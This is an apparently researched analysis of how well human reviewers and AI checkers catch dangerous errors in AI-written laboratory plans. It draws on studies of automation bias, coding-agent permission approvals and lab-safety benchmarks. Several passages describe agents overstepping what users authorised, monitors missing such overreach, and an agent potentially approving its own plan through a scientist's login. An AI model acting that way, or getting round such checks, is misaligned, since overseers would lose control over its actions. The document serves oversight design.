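Laboratories regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had rules for electronic approvals since 1997. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. It covers records that other FDA rules require, such as those from safety studies of a new drug or tests on batches for sale. Most academic autonomous laboratories fall outside it, but its main requirements are a useful model:

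- A signed record shows the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.
- The signature stays linked to its record, so that nobody can transfer it to another by ordinary means.
- Each signature belongs to one person and, unless it is biometric, has at least two parts, such as a user name and a password.
- An audit trail records when operators create, change or delete records, and a change must not hide the earlier entry.
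- The laboratory validates its system, limits access to authorised people and, where appropriate, has the software enforce the order of steps.

In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would not normally enforce some of these provisions, including those on validation and audit trails, but equivalent duties in its other rules still apply.

Part 11 does not generally require fingerprints. It does require further measures, such as encryption and digital signatures where necessary, if the people responsible for the records do not control access to the system. Customers of a cloud laboratory may well be in that position.

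The audit trail rule refers to the entries and actions of operators and was not written with AI agents in mind. A regulated laboratory should give each agent its own account, without the power to sign. If an agent works through a scientist's login, the log will attribute the agent's changes to the scientist, and the agent may be able to approve its own plan.

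## How well reviewers catch errors

A signature and a complete log show that a reviewer approved a run, but not that the reviewer would have noticed a mistake in it. If reviewers miss most of the serious errors, approval does little more than record consent. It could also do harm, because other people check less carefully once they see a signature. There seems to be no published study of how often reviewers catch dangerous plans in an autonomous laboratory, so most of the evidence comes from similar work, such as checking software and reading X-rays.

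### The AutoLabs trials with human users

The nearest thing to direct evidence is a small part of the AutoLabs study. Panapitiya and colleagues first tested the agents alone, then had people work with them on the same five requests.

| Help | Who gave it | Instructions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nobody | None | The baseline |
| Non-expert | Three data scientists or software engineers | Answer the agents' questions, but do not correct mistakes | Less accurate than no help on the simple and moderately difficult requests |
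| Expert | One systems engineer who knew the robot well | Answer questions and correct any mistakes | More accurate steps and amounts on most requests |

The trials with the three non-experts show that vague answers can make a plan worse. They don't show how well a non-expert would review a plan, because these participants were not allowed to correct anything.

The engineer caught some errors. The agents had left density out of one set of calculations and had failed to add a solid first in another, and they fixed both when the engineer asked. The engineer also had them remove a delay that would have made the reaction timers useless. But the engineer missed other errors, including the missing stirring speed and misplaced caps described earlier. In the timed reactions, the engineer overlooked an unneeded delay and a command that set the stirring speed to zero, which could be dangerous in a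 reaction that gives off heat.

Panapitiya and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from one user. The trials also did not measure how well the engineer noticed hazards, since nobody planted a dangerous step or counted the dangers the engineer caught. The engineer had also built the procedures in conversation with the agents, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished plan.

Panapitiya and colleagues conclude that experts should guide the overall strategy and leave the details to a well-prompted automated system. The advice on strategy is reasonable, but the advice on details is doubtful because AutoLabs itself left out the stirring speed and misplaced the caps. Ordinary software that checks every heated procedure for a stirring speed, a cap and a cooling step would be safer for those details.

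### Automation bias and code review

The other evidence on human reviewers is indirect. In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a usually reliable automated aid. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events.

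Expertise reduces reviewers' bias toward an AI's suggestions but doesn't remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Someone reviewing a finished AI plan is in a similar position, because they see a proposed answer before they have thought about the problem.

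Code review is closer to the task, and people find it hard even without AI. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none of them found all seven. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. About half (51%) said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what the agents produced. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how many errors reviewers caught, but the faulty electrolyte code that dispensed 1 µL instead of 100 µL was an example of this kind of plausible-looking error.

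Serious errors are probably also rare, which makes them easier to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has read 60 sound plans in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

### Permission requests from coding agents

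The largest body of data comes from programmers, whose coding agents often ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI model that checks each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

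Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the AI check the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. People might take more care with their own files, although Anthropic's data from real use also favor the AI check. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI check. This is one of the few comparisons of harm rather than approvals. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

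Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be more careful when approving an AI agent's actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). Developers working on safety-critical systems also did so more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey does not show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warning reviewers about accidents will make them careful.

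These figures are a strong reason not to ask a person to approve every command of a laboratory run, but they are a poor estimate of what a chemist would catch when reading one plan for half an hour. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch either, but the difference suggests that they read plans more critically than commands.

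Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. This works for software because users can often undo a bad change, but in a laboratory, an interruption may come after the reagent has been added to the vial.

### The surgical safety checklist

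Surgery provides rare evidence of how a compulsory check affects patients. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires the team to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes could have contributed.

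The Canadian province of Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The result does not rule out a modest benefit, up to about a one-fifth reduction in the odds of death.

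Hospitals had reported very high use of the checklist, but in an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used it. A team can tick a box in a second without stopping to discuss the patient, which takes cooperation and practice. If Leape was right, signatures on 100% of a laboratory's runs are weak evidence of careful review. The share of known errors that its reviewers catch would be much better evidence.

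### How many errors get through

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the reviewer's catch rate matters. Suppose an AI writes 500 plans, and 20 of them contain a serious error. Automatic checks catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 8. A careful reviewer catches 75% of those and leaves 2:

20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 2

Suppose 8 dangerous plans in a batch of 500 reach a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 75% of them would miss 2, while a tired reviewer who catches only 25% would miss 6. Three times as many dangerous plans would then reach the machines, even though all 500 plans would have the same automatic checks and signatures in both cases.

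Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the errors the software misses are no harder for the reviewer to catch than the others, but they may well be harder. Suppose the careful reviewer would catch 15 of the original 20 errors, still 75%. If those 15 include all 12 that the software catches, the reviewer finds only 3 of the remaining 8, and 5 get through. The table shows both extremes.

| Checks | Errors left if misses are unrelated | Errors left if misses overlap as much as possible |
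| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic checks alone | 8 | 8 |
| With a tired reviewer | 6 | 8 |
| With a careful reviewer | 2 | 5 |
| With two careful reviewers | 0.5 on average | 5 |

With complete overlap, the tired reviewer adds nothing and neither does the second careful one. Real cases should fall between the two columns.

In Anthropic's test, people were less likely to catch a dangerous command if the AI check had missed it too. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused 137 of those 937, or about 15%. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

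Automatic checks also make the remaining errors rarer. In the example, the reviewer sees 8 errors in 488 plans, or about one in 60, instead of one in 25. Wolfe's image searches suggest that this lower frequency alone could reduce the catch rate. The checks are still worth having, but a laboratory should measure its reviewers on plans that have already passed the checks.

### Whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards

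If human reviewers miss so many errors, a laboratory might also ask an AI to review the plans. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. No model scored above 70% when listing the hazards in a scenario, which is closer to a reviewer's job.

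In one scenario, students heated ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the danger of fire but left out burns and harmful vapour. Models covered about 70% of the expected answers on common hazards, but only 53% on mistakes in how people operate equipment. Giving the models safety documents made most of them worse, perhaps because the general advice led them to overlook details of the scenario. Tobias and Wahab's proposal that AI should look up safety information for every experiment therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it.

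Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. LABSHIELD, the 2026 test with pictures from a robot's cameras, included newer ones. Besides scoring the models overall, Sun and colleagues checked whether they recognised how dangerous the moderate- and high-risk tasks were.

| | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0% | 77.1% | 76.4% |
| Judged the danger correctly | 94.5% | 77.1% | 67.1% |
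| Underestimated the danger | 5.5% | 22.9% | 32.9% |

The people had relevant training and knew they were taking a safety test, so a tired reviewer would probably do worse. Part of the models' difficulty was visual. They tended to overlook transparent glassware, which would not matter when reading a written plan. Newer models may also do better on both tests.

*Safe-SDL* cites LabSafety Bench as evidence that safety must depend on limits built into the laboratory rather than on the model's judgement. The benchmark scores are weak evidence for this because they come from old models, but the conclusion still holds. Even a model that recognised 99% of hazards would miss some in a long campaign, and a heater cut-off works whether or not anyone foresaw the fault.

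### AI as first reviewer, second reviewer or replacement

An AI that reads plans first can send back those with obvious errors before a person spends time on them. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar step for their measuring agent, in which a separate chemical-safety agent assesses the hazards before a person approves the campaign's limits. The drawback is automation bias, since a reviewer who sees "no hazards found" at the top of the page may read the rest less carefully.

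Having the AI review second avoids this. The person records their concerns, then sees the AI's list and looks into any differences. This order saves no human time, so it makes most sense for plans that could injure someone. For milder hazards, the AI can go first and show the reviewer the problems it found, without an overall verdict.

Replacing the human reviewer with an AI is harder to justify. Anthropic's AI check did much better than people clicking through requests, but in LABSHIELD, trained and attentive people did much better than the models. Nobody seems to have compared a current AI with a careful expert on real laboratory plans. Anthropic says its check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses its engineers examined,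 the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

Replacing human reviewers with an AI check makes more sense where they would otherwise approve hundreds of harmless runs by habit. Within an approved range of low-hazard experiments, an AI check combined with fixed limits would probably catch more errors than such a reviewer, though a person must still be accountable for the range.

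The AI model that reviews a plan should be different from the one that wrote it. Some AutoLabs configurations used the same reasoning model, o3-mini, to write and check plans. The agents kept splitting one addition of water into several, despite instructions not to in both the main prompt and the checks. This was only wasteful, but if the model were wrong about which chemicals are compatible, its review would miss that error in the same way. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, so a laboratory should test a pair of models on known errors before relying on one to catch the other's mistakes.

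A reviewing AI's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check worse at catching agents that overstepped. A laboratory could likewise show the reviewing AI the goal, materials and code, but not the planner's argument that the experiment is safe.

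False alarms also matter. The fast first stage of Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. At that rate, the 480 sound plans in the example would produce about 41 false alarms, twice the number of real errors. A slower second stage cut the rate to 0.4%, or about 2 plans, but let through 17% of dangerous actions, up from 6.6%. When a plan could injure someone, it is usually worth accepting more false alarms, as long as reviewers have time to examine them.

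### Measuring and improving reviewers

Asking for fewer approvals is not enough to make reviewers catch more errors, even though testers caught less as requests piled up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those 7. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far.

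The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. An approved range that sends every difficult case back to the reviewer has the same weakness. The range should prohibit some actions outright, such as putting DMSO and a strong oxidant in the same well, so that reviewers don't have to make that decision again when they are tired.

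The best way to find out whether reviewers are reading the plans is to plant test errors. Someone adds a known fault to a sound plan, such as a missing cooling step, and puts it in the review queue. Airports test X-ray screeners in the same way, by adding images of fake weapons to scans of bags. The laboratory's software must block every planted plan from reaching the machines, even if a reviewer approves it, and reviewers should know that the tests exist. Planted errors also make faults more common in the queue, which should help reviewers stay alert, though nobody seems to have tested this in an autonomous laboratory.

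Measuring a reviewer's catch rate usefully takes a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. A reviewer who reads 20 plans a week, one in ten with a planted error, needs 20 weeks to reach 40, so a small laboratory may have to pool its reviewers' results. It should also vary the faults and record catch rates separately for chemistry, code and shutdown procedures, because a reviewer with a good average can still miss every missing cap.

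Telling reviewers what to look for can help a great deal. In an experiment with 150 developers, Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) found that asking them to consider security made them about eight times as likely to spot a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. It is therefore better to ask a reviewer whether anything in an experiment plan could overheat than to ask only for approval.

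The case for a second reviewer depends on the two reviews being independent. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine, but a 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that this prevents more errors than a single check. When Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses in a children's hospital, the nurses usually did the second check but rarely did it independently. In a laboratory, the second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict and should preferably know a different field, since for most runs adding an engineer will help more than adding another chemist.

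Research on software code review gives some support for limiting the length of review sessions. A widely cited SmartBear study of code review at Cisco recommended reading no more than 400 lines at once and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. SmartBear sells review software, and findings about code may not apply to laboratory experiments, but the advice is consistent with Anthropic's finding that people catch fewer errors as a session goes on. A laboratory can set its own limit by measuring when reviewers start to catch a smaller share of planted errors. It can also flag approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the plan, although a reviewer can get around this check by leaving the page open.

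When reviewers score low, managers should first change the workload, the approval sheet or the training. If managers fire someone for a poor score, reviewers will warn each other about the planted plans, and the recorded catch rates will no longer measure how well reviewers catch errors.

### Whether review throws away the speed

People buy autonomous laboratories to go faster, and a person who reads every plan slows them down. Anthropic reports that business users who switched from manual approval to the AI check completed about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have been the first to switch. Reading GPT-5's 480 plates at Ginkgo would have taken 120 hours at 15 minutes each.

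In the example, a careful reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of the 488 remaining plans works for 122 hours and stops 6 serious errors, or about 20 hours per error. That time is worth spending to prevent a fire, but not to save a plate of food dye. The objection is therefore valid for harmless runs, which a laboratory should approve as a range rather than one by one.

For the rest, the laboratory can save most of the review time and keep much of the benefit by reading only the most hazardous plans. Suppose a quick hazard rating picks out 100 of the 488 plans, and those contain 6 of the 8 remaining errors. Reading only those 100 takes 25 hours and stops 4.5 errors on average, which is three-quarters of what reading all 488 would stop, in about a fifth of the time. Of the 3.5 errors left, 2 are in plans rated less hazardous. The rating can be wrong, so the reviewer should also read a random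 sample of the other 388 plans.
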